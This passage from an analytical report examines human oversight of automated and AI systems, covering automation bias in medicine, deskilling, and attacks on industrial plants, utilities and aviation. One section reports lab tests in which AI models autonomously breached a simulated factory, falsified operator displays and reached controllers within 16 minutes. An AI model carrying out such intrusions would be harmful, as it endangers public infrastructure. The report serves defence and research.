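The machine itself can also mislead the expert supervising it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides automation bias into two kinds of mistake. In an error of commission, the expert follows bad advice despite evidence against it, as when a caseworker approves a doubtful claim because the system has marked it as valid. In an error of omission, the expert fails to act because the machine gave no prompt, as when an operator overlooks rising pressure because no alarm has sounded.

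Some experiments test whether experts notice wrong advice from a machine. According to *Augmentation or erosion*, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with the help of a system that deliberately gave wrong suggestions for some cases. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* reports that the radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the advice was correct. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 19.8% among inexperienced readers, 24.8% among moderately experienced ones and 45.5% among very experienced ones.

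Experience helped, but the most experienced readers still got more than half of these cases wrong. The inexperienced readers' error rate of about 80% happens to match the one used for a deferential expert in the theory section's layering example. The study compared right advice with wrong advice, so it doesn't show how often the same radiologists would have erred with no advice.

*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching* has that baseline, because people interpreted X-ray images before and after seeing the AI's feedback. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. For students the fall was 9.6 points. Wrong feedback did much less damage than with the mammograms, perhaps because people had already committed themselves to an answer. The tasks also differed, so the order may not be the reason,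 but an organisation could easily try having people give their own answer first.

On those figures, the AI could be wrong in nearly three quarters of cases before the readers did worse with it than without it, because a gain of 13.4 points in 26% of cases roughly offsets a loss of 4.8 points in the other 74%. The AI would therefore be well worth having in ordinary use, but when an attacker chooses the case, the reader loses the 4.8 points with no gain to offset them.

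The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a larger simulation, with 223 healthcare professionals, that had similar results. Correct AI advice made an accurate decision ten times as likely, which must refer to the odds unless people were almost always wrong without help. Incorrect advice made them less accurate than they were without help. The review also finds that people defer more to AI when an answer is hard to check, and that the AI's explanations sometimes increase trust in its wrong answers.

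Warnings have had mixed results. *Responsible Use* reports that clinicians reading chest X-rays followed wrong advice even after researchers had told them that the system was unreliable. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, which used an invented disease and invented tissue samples, warnings made people less likely to adopt a biased AI's mistakes. Perhaps a general warning is easier to apply to a simple classification than to an X-ray, where knowing that the machine is sometimes wrong doesn't reveal whether it is wrong this time.

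### Deference can be the sensible choice

It would be unfair to treat all of this as laziness. Suppose that each case has two possible answers, that a model is right in 98% of cases and an expert in 95%, and that their mistakes are independent. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong:

Expert wrong, model right: 0.05 × 0.98 = 4.9% of cases

Model wrong, expert right: 0.02 × 0.95 = 1.9% of cases

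When the expert and the model disagree, the model is right 72% of the time (4.9 / 6.8), so an expert who knows nothing else about the case should change her answer. She would be right in 95% of cases if she always kept to her own judgement, and in 98% if she always deferred.

An attacker chooses cases that the model will get wrong, so the advice to defer to the model is wrong for those cases. The expert can't tell from the disagreement alone whether she is looking at one of them. She needs a reason specific to the case, such as a reading from a second gauge or a telephone call to the claimant. Telling her to trust the model less in general would make her less accurate every ordinary day in return for protection on a rare one.

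Her employer may add to the pressure. In the Science Media Centre's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Allan Tucker of Brunel University of London imagines an expert who overrules an AI, turns out to be mistaken and has to defend the decision. Agreeing with the AI would have been safer for her, and an attacker benefits from this existing incentive.

No attacker took part in these experiments on advice. The experimenters decided when the machine would be wrong, or used its natural mistakes, whereas an attacker would pick cases where the wrong answer looked plausible. An attacker might also alter the evidence along with the advice. If somebody added a tumour to a scan and an AI assistant then reported it, the report would match what the radiologist saw, and she would have no reason to look further.

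### Bainbridge's ironies

The experts discussed so far were as skilled as they had been before the machine arrived. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave reasons to doubt that their skill would last in *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 article about industrial process control. Designers automate a job partly because they think people are unreliable, but they leave the operator the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate. The operator also has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

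Watching the machine and taking over from it both depend on skills that people keep up by doing the work, most of which the machine now does. An operator usually takes over when something has gone wrong, so she needs more skill than when she ran the plant every day, but she has had less practice. Watching is poor practice because people struggle to stay attentive to something that rarely changes. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a person, may require the most spending on training.

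She also explained why a company might not notice the problem for years. The first people to supervise an automatic system learned the job by hand, and they take those skills with them when they retire. The operators at Yokkaichi belonged to this first generation.

Experiments offer some support, though little of it comes from control rooms. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which doctors' eyes moved less while an AI looked for growths in the bowel, and another in which people reading mammograms found fewer cancers when they expected help from a computer. In both, the experts were supervising a machine and seem to have searched less thoroughly. Outside medicine, a 2016 study by Haslbeck and Hoermann linked heavy automation to weaker manual flying among pilots.

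### Doctors without their AI

Budzyń and colleagues studied what happens when the AI is switched off. Four Polish clinics had introduced software that marks suspected growths on the screen during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. The clinics switched the software on or off according to the date, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months afterwards.

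The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience. Before AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. After it was introduced, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without it, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

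With the AI switched on, the same clinics found an adenoma in 25.3% of examinations. The AI seems to help when this rate is compared with AI-free days in the same months, but not when it is compared with the doctors' earlier rate of 28.4%, although that difference could be chance. Tucker read the paper as showing that AI still finds more disease overall, but that is true only when the baseline is the later, lower rate without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that some randomised trials have overstated the benefits of AI by comparing it with doctors who had already come to rely on it.

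The study was observational, and much else changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London told the Science Media Centre that the fall might have occurred because doctors were tired or hurried. He also doubted that someone with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that doctors might merely have changed their habits.

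Two of the study's results are further reasons for caution. Detection rates fell most at the clinics where they had started highest, which can happen by chance alone, since an unusually good period tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. And the five women among the 19 doctors accounted for about two thirds of the missing detections. Their rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the men's fell from 25.2% to the same 22.4%, a change too small to distinguish from chance. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, so any growths the doctors were missing were probably not mainly the most dangerous ones.

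Whether the doctors had lost a skill or a habit would make little difference to an attacker. Someone who has stopped searching carefully will miss things when the machine fails, even if a week of practice would restore her performance. The difference matters to an employer, because a habit is easier to restore than a skill.

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, argue that such a decline would not be a reason for alarm, because people sensibly move their attention to other tasks once a tool handles one reliably, as they did with calculators. They consider this unsafe only if the institution fails to preserve the skills it needs when the tool is absent or misleading, and they recommend regular practice with the AI off. But the Polish doctors were already working without AI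 in nearly half of their examinations. If the decline was real, that much unaided work didn't prevent it, and an operator whose controller runs all year gets far less unaided practice.

### A trial that found no loss

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The study counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 mm, a measure that doesn't require a laboratory to identify the growth.

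| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After its removal, neither group differed reliably from its starting point once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. Three of the six experienced doctors got worse and three got better.

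The trial doesn't rule out a modest loss. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase, and by then they had been learning the job for about two years, which could have hidden a decline. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a growth could plausibly have fallen by as much as 24%. A drop as large as the 31% in the Polish analysis looks unlikely, though the two studies counted different things.

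Pedersen and colleagues offer another explanation for the disagreement. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when they were tested, while the Norwegian doctors had gone back to working without it. Any effect may wear off with practice. That would reassure a hospital that decides to abandon its AI, but an operator whose controller suddenly fails has had no time to practise without it. The Polish study is closer to that kind of emergency, but it is also the weaker of the two. In their published reply to critics, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori describe their work as a source of hypotheses and call for proper trials.

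### The combination nobody has tested

The table sorts the main experiments by who made the decision. A dash means that the study did not measure that arrangement.

| Study | Attacker? | Expert alone | Expert with machine | Machine alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues, pilots | Yes | – | All flights stayed safe, with delays | – |
| Mirsky and colleagues, altered scans | Yes | 94% wrong | – | 93% wrong |
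| Mammograms with planted errors | No | – | 55–80% wrong when the advice was wrong | – |
| Budzyń and colleagues, adenomas found | No | 28.4% before AI, 22.4% after | 25.3% | – |
| Pedersen and colleagues, growths found by experienced doctors | No | 28.3% before AI, 27.2% after | 26.7% | – |

Many organisations that adopt AI for critical work intend to keep an expert supervising it, and none of these experiments tested an attack on that arrangement. The pilots' situation came closest, but they were supervising single-purpose warning devices, which they could switch off and still fly the aircraft. An AI system that runs a process or assesses a claim does more of the job, so an expert who stops trusting it must take over more work.

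For a direct test, a researcher could give Mirsky and colleagues' altered scans to radiologists working alone, to radiologists with an AI assistant that reads the same files, and to the assistant by itself. Repeating the test with radiologists who had used the assistant for a year would separate deference from lost skill. At a plant like Yokkaichi, engineers could run a similar test on the simulator that trained the controller. They could falsify a level reading and compare operators who set the valves by hand before 2022 with colleagues who have only watched the AI do it.

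## Incidents in industrial plants and utilities

There seems to be no public case of an attacker exploiting an AI system that made decisions in an industrial plant. This is only weak evidence that such systems are safe, because few plants have given AI direct control, companies often keep intrusions secret, and engineers who find a valve in the wrong position may not consider whether someone manipulated the AI system.

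The well-documented attacks hit ordinary automation, such as controllers that follow fixed programs and the screens on which operators watch them. They therefore bear on the narrower question of how much human operators and manual fallback helped when an attacker took over the automation or falsified its data. That depends on who or what noticed each attack, what limited the harm and how long recovery took.

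### False readings at Natanz

Stuxnet, a malicious program that most researchers attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Ralph Langner, a German control-systems engineer who analysed the code, found two attacks in it. The older one closed valves to raise the pressure inside the centrifuges. It first recorded 21 seconds of normal readings, then replayed them in a loop while the valves were shut. The later one changed the centrifuges' speed.

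During the older attack, operators would have seen the plant running normally on their screens. The automatic protection against excess pressure didn't help either, because the attack ran on the controllers that provided it. Centrifuges of this type often broke anyway, so a few more failures were not an obvious sign of sabotage. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. A Belarusian antivirus company discovered Stuxnet only in June 2010, while investigating a customer's computers that kept restarting.

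The attacker controlled all the evidence on the operators' screens, as with the radiologists who read the altered scans. Langner thought workers in the centrifuge hall could have heard the machines slow down and speed up again during the later attack if they had taken off their ear protection. An AI operator that relied on the same readings would have been fooled too. A simple program might have detected the replay, because real instruments almost never produce exactly the same 21 seconds of readings twice.

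### Restoring power by hand in Ukraine

On 23 December 2015, attackers broke into three Ukrainian electricity distribution companies and opened circuit breakers through the operators' own control software. The operators noticed immediately. At one company, an operator watched the cursor move across his screen but could not regain control of it to stop the attack.

The attackers had also disabled the devices that carried commands to the substations, so operators couldn't close the breakers again from the control rooms. Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand. About 230,000 customers lost power for up to six hours, according to the industry analysis that Nathan Hammer cites in a newsletter on attacks against utilities. More than two months later, Kim Zetter reported in *Wired* that the control centres were still not fully working. She also reported that many American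 utilities would have found it harder to restore power because their equipment lacked manual controls.

Attackers can anticipate that staff will restore power by hand and plan for it. In December 2016, another attack cut power at a transmission substation near Kyiv, and staff restored it manually in about an hour. Joe Slowik, then at the industrial security company Dragos, later argued that the attackers had also tried to disable protective relays, which disconnect equipment when a fault occurs. The attempt failed because of a programming mistake, but if it had worked, crews could have damaged equipment by reconnecting lines without protection. If Slowik is right, the attackers expected a manual restoration and meant it to cause some of the damage.

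### A safety system that shut down the plant

In 2017, attackers gained access to the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia, which shut down the process if pressure or temperature becomes dangerous. They installed a program, later named Triton, that could have let them change the safety logic. But a mistake they made caused a mismatch between the controllers' redundant processors, and the controllers shut down part of the plant.

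The first shutdown was in June. Engineers found nothing wrong with the safety equipment and restarted the plant, and the intruders kept their access. Investigators found the malicious program only after another shutdown in August. The human experts had therefore mistaken evidence of an attack for an ordinary fault, and the safety equipment had gone into a safe state without detecting the attack.

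This supports the case for interlocks, although the controllers shut down because the attackers' mistake caused an internal error, not because they had measured a dangerous pressure. More careful attackers might have disabled the protection unnoticed. The controllers also had a physical key switch that can block changes to their programs, but the manufacturer, Schneider Electric, said it had been left in the position that allows changes.

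### Aliquippa and Oldsmar

In November 2023, a controller at a water booster station near Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, displayed the message "You have been hacked". According to Hammer, the controller was connected to the internet and still had its factory password. Staff disconnected it and manually ran the station, which pumps water to two townships. *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a joint advisory from the FBI and CISA, attributes the campaign behind the attack, which compromised at least 75 devices, to a group affiliated with Iran's Revolutionary Guard.

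The attackers at Aliquippa announced themselves, so staff didn't have to detect anything subtle. The same happened in September 2024 at Arkansas City, Kansas, where a ransom note appeared on the water utility's monitors and its control screens went black. HPPR's *Kansas lawmakers hear about efforts to secure utilities* (2026) reports that the intruders had already had access for three or four days. Staff ran the system by hand and the water supply was unaffected, but the city spent $165,000 on investigation, legal advice and replacement equipment, not counting overtime. People were a good fallback in both cases, but neither case shows that they were good at noticing an attack.

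The most famous report of an operator noticing an attack may have been a false alarm. In February 2021, the sheriff responsible for Oldsmar, Florida, announced that an intruder had raised the setting for sodium hydroxide, a caustic chemical used in water treatment, from 100 to 11,100 parts per million. An operator had seen the cursor moving and quickly restored the setting. Two years later, the former city manager said an employee had probably caused the change by mistake, and the FBI said it had been unable to confirm a targeted intrusion.

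If the Oldsmar incident was an employee's mistake, it still shows that an operator can correct a dangerous setting, but not how well operators detect attackers. Even by the sheriff's account, the water would have taken more than a day to reach homes and passed other sensors on the way, so the operator was not the only protection.

### The attacks of 2026

American agencies warned in April 2026 that a group affiliated with Iran was disrupting industrial controllers at water, energy and government sites. Their July update describes attacks more like Stuxnet than the one at Aliquippa. The attackers had altered data on operators' displays and disabled shutdown and alarm logic, which allowed systems to become unsafe without warning the operators. At one site, the altered program still performed its ordinary functions but overrode the instructions that kept the system within safe operating limits.

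In these attacks, the shutdown logic ran on the controllers that the attackers had reprogrammed, so it was not a true interlock. An operator watching the altered displays would also have had little reliable information.

Much cruder attacks began a few days after the update. On 26 and 27 July, attackers hit more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota. FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) says that utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents by 30 July. The attackers locked operators out by changing the controllers' passwords and network addresses. Some utilities lost water pressure and some had flooding. WSB-TV's *Attacks on water supply* later reported a total of 12 states, citing ABC News.

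The methods resemble those of the Iranian-affiliated group, but no agency had formally attributed the Minnesota attacks as of early August, according to *Review of the July 2026 Cyberattacks Against U.S. Water and Wastewater Systems* (2026) by the security company LevelBlue. LevelBlue also describes an attack in Quebec a few days earlier, which the municipality confirmed. The table combines LevelBlue's accounts with local reports.

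| Place | What the attackers disrupted | How service continued | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saint-Noël, Quebec | Drinking-water station | The operator intervened with help from the regional authority | Noticed after about half an hour |
| Braham, Minnesota | Controls of the well and treatment plant | Water stored in the tower, then a manual restart | About 90 minutes to two hours |
| Plymouth, Minnesota | Links to two water towers and several sewage pumping stations | Manual operation | Links restored by Tuesday 28 July |
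| South St. Paul, Minnesota | Some automated water controls | Manual operation | Not published |
| Clayton County, Georgia | Pump stations | Staff restored service, but pressure fell in some areas | Hours |

KXXV's *FBI investigates as Michigan joins Minnesota in reporting cyberattacks* (2026) also reports cyberattacks on nine systems in Michigan. An official said all nine were operating safely.

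Reports conflict on some details. WaterWorld's *Multiple Minnesota water utilities investigate coordinated cyberattack* dates the Braham attack to 13 July, probably by mistake, since other accounts place it among the attacks two weeks later. LevelBlue says that Braham asked residents to use less water, but Help Net Security's *Coordinated cyberattack hits more than 30 Minnesota water utilities* (2026) reported that no Minnesota city had asked residents to change their water use. In Georgia, a spokesperson told WSB-TV that staff had restored service before the public supply was affected, but FOX 5 Atlanta's *Clayton County Water Authority* reports lower pressure in the north of the county and a precautionary boil-water notice, which the utility lifted after tests.

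These differences don't change the main result. People kept water flowing, or restored it within hours, at every site in the table. But only four of the affected Minnesota cities had identified themselves, and utilities that coped well have more reason to do so than those that didn't.

### When manual operation is not enough

The official notices include no case of a utility trying to switch to manual operation and failing, but some utilities seem to have managed better than others. The FBI and EPA say that the damage depended partly on a utility's ability to switch, the type of controller, and whether the controller ran equipment or only monitored it. CISA (2026) reported "boil water notices and sustained manual operations", so some utilities ran manually for longer than a single repair would take.

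Braham shows what can happen between losing the controls and restarting by hand. The plant stopped, and the town of about 1,700 people lived on the water in its tower. IBTimes UK's *Iran-Linked Hackers Hit 36 Minnesota Water Systems* puts the time that staff needed at roughly 90 minutes. A fuller tower would have given them longer, and an empty one would have given them no time at all. Manual fallback prevents an interruption only if

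time to notice + time to reach and restart the equipment < time until stored water runs out

Suppose a utility has 12 pump stations, three crews and enough stored water for six hours. Each station takes a crew 40 minutes, including the drive. If staff notice the attack after half an hour, the three crews finish three hours and ten minutes after it began. A single crew would need eight and a half hours, so the stored water would run out before it reached every station, even if the crew could run every pump.

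Automation can weaken the manual fallback by reducing staff, even if nobody loses any skill. Hammer notes that remote connections let two people run a plant that used to need six. This saves labor every day, but the other four people would be useful during an attack. If an AI system later replaced the remaining two, a utility might still have written manual procedures but nobody to carry them out.

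Operators sometimes shut down equipment they can still control. In February 2020, ransomware encrypted the screens at an American gas pipeline operator. According to Hammer, CISA said that the operator never lost control of its equipment, but the company still shut the pipeline for about two days because staff could no longer see what the equipment was doing. The shutdown was expensive but probably sensible for a gas pipeline. A water utility can't shut down as freely, because low pressure can let untreated groundwater into the pipes.

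The water attacks also give a stronger reason to keep people near the equipment than to keep an expert in charge of each decision. The attackers locked everyone out of the controllers, so an AI operator that used them would have been locked out too. People could help because they could go to a pump and turn it on. A technician who had never chosen a pressure setting might have managed that, provided the pump had a local switch. The Yokkaichi column would be harder to run by hand, because setting its two valves takes an operator's judgement.

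The FBI and EPA suspect that attackers could repeat their success because outside contractors had given several utilities similar network set-ups. This is an example of correlated failure in ordinary automation. The human fallback didn't fail in the same way, because each utility had its own staff and more than 30 towns could send people out on the same morning. A single company operating all these utilities remotely with a few experts would not have had that advantage, whether or not it used AI.

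### Sixteen minutes

AI may be reducing the time people have to notice an intrusion and respond. On 6 October 2026, Booz Allen Hamilton, an American consultancy, published the results of laboratory tests in which AI models attacked an isolated copy of a manufacturing plant. In one run, a model went from breaching the outer network to acting inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set*.

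The test plant had hundreds of devices, including real controllers, a motor drive and a robotic arm. The models received the boundaries of its networks and general directions, but no engineering documents. They reached all eight goals Booz Allen had set. In one test, a model altered the wrong version of the operators' screen, saw that nothing had changed, found the right version and took over the display. It also found a gateway with open connections to 14 devices, including every programmable controller it had identified.

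The model generated a claim that it could send commands to those controllers and make the screens show false information at the same time. Eurasia Review's *The Factory Is Still Running* points out that the model inferred this, and that the test did not show a real operator being deceived. The consultancy chose the goals and the plant, and nobody has independently repeated the work. People approved each exploit and each physical action. *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026), in the Greek trade publication InfoCom, describes the findings as preliminary and says that the consultancy withheld the names of the two models.

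These attacks used AI against ordinary automation, so they don't show that an AI operator would have been easier to deceive than a person. Similar work also seems to be happening outside the laboratory. TechRadar's *Hackers are using “evolved” capabilities in AI-generated malware* quotes an August advisory in which American agencies said AI-written scripts were "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to attack Siemens controllers. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the agencies thought most of this activity was preparation for later attacks. Help Net Security notes that nobody has publicly attributed the year's physically damaging incidents to AI.

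### Faster responses or fixed safeguards?

If the 16 minutes are realistic, an attacker as fast as Booz Allen's model would have reached the controls at Saint-Noël or Arkansas City before staff noticed. The operator at Saint-Noël, who did well by ordinary standards, noticed the attack after about half an hour, and the staff at Arkansas City found out after three or four days. Villadiego concludes in *How AI protects critical infrastructure from emerging global threats* that AI-driven network security is "the only practical way" to manage such threats. A program that recognises an intrusion in seconds and cuts the connection could act in time, and small utilities can't pay somebody to watch the network all night.

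Villadiego runs a company that sells this kind of product. Booz Allen also sells a tool for autonomous response, according to Help Net Security's *Booz Allen’s Vellox brings AI vs. AI defense to protect critical infrastructure* (2026). ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen* reports the consultancy's claim that automated countermeasures cut the success of AI attackers by more than 95%, again in the company's own tests. The argument may still be right despite these commercial interests, but the speed of an attack is a reason to want any defence that works in time, including defences that don't have to react at all.

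In one run of Booz Allen's test, a setting that allowed only local control prevented a model from starting a motor remotely. This protection didn't depend on detecting the model or identifying its command as suspicious, so it would have worked equally well against an attack that took one minute. The models often found another route when something blocked them, but they mostly relied on default passwords and on devices that accept commands without checking who sent them. The 16-minute time partly reflects how easy those weaknesses made the attack.

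A better-defended network can take much longer to compromise. The UK AI Security Institute built a hardened office network and had OpenAI models try to take control of it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) gives median times of 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The network had no industrial equipment and the goal was different, so these times can't be compared directly with the 16 minutes. Nobody responded to the attack, and a configuration mistake helped the models. Still, 15 hours would give a human team a chance to act if something alerted them early.

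Once an intruder reaches a controller, the time left before anyone gets hurt depends on the equipment. A tank may take hours to overflow, which gives a person time to intervene. A robotic arm can injure someone in a second, which is too fast for a person to stop and perhaps too fast for an AI that has to work out what is happening. A fixed limit on the arm's speed or a guard that cuts its power is better suited to preventing such injuries, as long as the attacker can't change it over the network.

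The last condition is hard to meet. The 2026 attacks disabled shutdown logic that ran on the same controller as the process, and the intruders in Saudi Arabia reached safety controllers that were separate. A key switch set to block program changes might have stopped them. The FBI and EPA now tell water utilities to check that a controller's program has not been tampered with, and then to keep the switch in that position.

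Fixed safeguards also can't deal with everything that Booz Allen's models did. The gateway with 14 open connections was supposed to send commands to those controllers, so a rule that blocked all of its commands would have stopped the plant. Someone or something has to recognise that the commands are abnormal, and an automated system may be the only option fast enough. But disconnecting the gateway could leave operators unable to see the process, as the ransomware did at the gas pipeline, and an attacker could trigger the disconnection deliberately. Automatic disconnection is therefore safest in a plant that can keep running, or stop safely, without the network. A utility that wants a faster response still needs local controls and people who can run the plant manually.

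AI can also help defenders before an attack, when speed matters less and a mistake does less damage. PNNL, an American national laboratory, used an AI system called ALOHA to reconstruct an attack of more than 100 steps on a simulated water-treatment plant (PNNL, 2026). Preparing a defence took three hours, whereas reconstructing such an attack would usually take weeks. Engineers can then check the proposed changes before installing them, and the AI never needs control of a pump.

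Many utilities have yet to make much simpler changes. TechRadar's *We need to stop confusing compliance with security* reports that the security company Securin counted 791 MicroLogix 1400 controllers still accessible from the internet on 17 November 2026, after nearly four months of official warnings to disconnect them. The MicroLogix 1400 is one of the two models that attackers targeted in July.

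## Incidents in aviation

Airline pilots already work with machines that steer the aircraft, warn of danger and sometimes issue instructions. Attackers and faulty sensors have fed false data to some of these machines. Nearly all of the machines are conventional automation, so the incidents can't show how a learned model would respond to an attack. They do provide evidence on whether pilots can correct a machine that has false data, and on what happens when the machine is right and the person is wrong.

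### How a false position spreads

A satellite-navigation receiver finds its position by timing radio signals. Each satellite broadcasts where it is and when it sent the signal. For satellite *i*, the receiver measures an apparent distance

*ρ*ᵢ = |*x* − *s*ᵢ| + *cb*

where *x* is the receiver's position, *s*ᵢ is the satellite's, *c* is the speed of light and *b* is the error in the receiver's clock. Position has three coordinates and the clock error adds a fourth unknown, so the receiver needs at least four satellites. It solves for position and time together, which is why false signals can corrupt both.

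Satellite navigation signals are very weak by the time they reach an aircraft, and a stronger transmitter can overpower them. Jamming blocks them with noise, so the receiver can no longer calculate its position. Spoofing replaces them with false signals. NBAA (2024), the American business aviation association, considers spoofing the greater concern because the data is wrong "but still considered valid" by the aircraft's navigation systems. Some attackers jam the true signals before sending false ones.

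The false position goes to the flight management system, which guides the aircraft along its route. NBAA warns that crews may notice the aircraft turning to follow a false course. The false position can also reach the inertial reference system, which uses gyroscopes and accelerometers to track movement without an outside signal. Inertial errors grow over time, so many aircraft use a "hybrid" mode that corrects them with GPS. EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, lists drift in this hybrid position among the effects of interference. A pilot who checks GPS against the hybrid position may therefore be comparing the false signal with itself. Carrying several GPS receivers doesn't solve this, because they all receive the same false signal.

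GPS spoofing may make an aircraft's clock jump to a wrong time or date. Pilots and controllers exchange some instructions as text messages, which depend on correct time. The GPS Spoofing Workgroup (2024), an industry group, advises crews to switch the clock to its internal setting to protect these messages.

The enhanced ground proximity warning system compares the aircraft's position with a stored map of the ground ahead. If a false position places the aircraft among mountains, the system may warn the crew to pull up while they are over the sea. A false position over flat land would be more dangerous, because the map-based warning could stay silent as the aircraft approached a hill. An older part of the system measures height above the ground by radio and would still work, but it gives less notice of steep terrain ahead.

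Crews can stop the flight management system from using GPS, but according to the GPS Spoofing Workgroup's guidance, this doesn't protect the terrain warning system. The workgroup also found that the terrain warning system doesn't operate correctly after spoofing, even when true GPS signals return. OPSGROUP's *Technical Guide GPS Spoofing* (2024) lists the weather radar and the aircraft's own position broadcasts among the other affected systems.

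### How common interference has become

No single count of GPS interference incidents covers the whole world. The Hitavada's *Rising GPS interference incidents a concern* (2025) gives estimates from IATA, the airlines' trade association, which pools flight data from its members. bb.lv's *GPS-помех над Латвией стало меньше, но проблема не исчезла* (2026) gives figures from Latvia's air traffic service, and Frunze's *Aproape patru avioane pe zi au rămas fără semnal GPS* (2026) reports complaints from pilots flying over Moldova.

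| Area | What is counted | Earlier figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| IATA's flight data | GPS losses per 1,000 flights | 31 in 2022 | 59 in 2025 |
| Latvia | Recorded cases of interference | 1,276 in 2025 | 848 in January to October 2026 |
| Moldova | Reports of lost or false GPS signals | 98 in 2025 | 750 from 1 January to 24 November 2026 |

Latvia's figure for 2026 is 27.7% lower than for the same months of 2025, but the country had only 26 cases in all of 2022. Most of these counts combine jamming and spoofing. Engineering News' *IATA highlights current significant threats to civil aviation* separates them and reports that jamming incidents in an IATA database rose by 67% between 2023 and 2025, while spoofing incidents rose by 193%.

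Pilots' reports understate the amount of interference. Frunze cites a September 2026 analysis by Europe's air navigation organisation, which found that crews report less than 10% of detected interference. According to IO+'s *GPS disruption affects dozens of aircraft over the Netherlands* (2026), a disturbance in November affected about 50 aircraft for 20 minutes, but only seven of those bound for Schiphol reported it. Moldova's chief accident investigator attributes part of his country's increase in reports to crews reporting more diligently, but radio monitoring there also found more interference in October.

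So far, pilots have coped with GPS interference. Two crews approaching Chișinău in the autumn of 2026 lost GPS, broke off their approaches and landed with other guidance. GAO, which audits the American government, attributes the disruption of flights around Dallas in 2022 to spoofing. More than 230 departures were late, and pilots used ground-based navigation aids and directions from radar controllers (GAO, *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns*, 2026). IATA (2026) puts the accident rate at 1.32 per million flights in 2025, down from 1.42 the year before, so interference has not caused a visible rise in accidents.

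These successes depended on both skill and equipment outside the aircraft. Aviation authorities have been closing some ground beacons because satellite navigation seemed to make them redundant. A pilot who rejects a false GPS position still needs another way to find the runway, and so would an AI.

### Warnings that pilots learn to disbelieve

At 35,000 feet, a crew can be certain that a terrain warning is false, because no mountain is that high. False warnings are so common in spoofed airspace that the workgroup's guidance lets crews inhibit the map-based alerts at cruising altitude, if their airline has approved the procedure. The crew must remember to restore the alerts before descending, when a warning could be true. The workgroup calls the number of false alerts "astounding" and considers the degraded terrain warning its greatest safety concern.

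The same reasoning led to a fatal crash in May 2012, although nobody had attacked the aircraft. A Sukhoi Superjet was on a demonstration flight in cloud near Mount Salak in Indonesia when its terrain system issued a warning to pull up. The captain assumed that the map database was wrong and switched the warning off. The aircraft hit the mountain 38 seconds after the first alert, killing 45 people. Indonesian investigators later found in a simulator that the crew could have avoided the crash by reacting within 24 seconds.

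An attacker could try to make a crew ignore a genuine terrain warning by first triggering repeated false ones, which led many pilots in the simulator study to switch systems off. There seems to be no published case of spoofing causing a crew to ignore a genuine terrain warning, but the Superjet crash shows how little time such a crew would have to recover.

### False collision orders near Washington

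The traffic collision avoidance system (TCAS), one of the three systems in the simulator study, exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft to detect whether a collision is close. In early March 2025, it gave aircraft near Washington's Reagan National Airport ten orders to avoid traffic that wasn't there. Three aircraft broke off their landings, according to a letter to two cabinet secretaries from House Transportation Committee Democrats (2025) and their colleagues on the Homeland Security Committee. The letter doesn't cover how crews responded to the other orders.

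The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) analysed the radio spectrum and traced the alerts to a counter-drone system that the Secret Service had switched on at a nearby military site. The FAA had approved the system only for certain frequencies and with filters, and found that the Secret Service had operated it outside those limits without notifying the FAA. FlightGlobal reports that the FAA's acting head also confirmed a senator's account that the Navy had been using the same frequency band as TCAS. The cause of the interference seems well established, although Flying's *Secret Service Denies Involvement in False TCAS Alerts* reports that the Secret Service denied involvement.

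Although accidental, the incident shows that a transmitter on the ground can trigger these orders in real aircraft. The crews had good reason to take the orders seriously, because a collision near the same airport had killed 67 people on 29 January.

A simple calculation explains why pilots should usually obey TCAS even when false orders are common. Let *p* be the probability that an order is genuine, *C* the cost of a collision and *M* the cost of an unnecessary manoeuvre. If obeying prevents the collision, the crew should obey when

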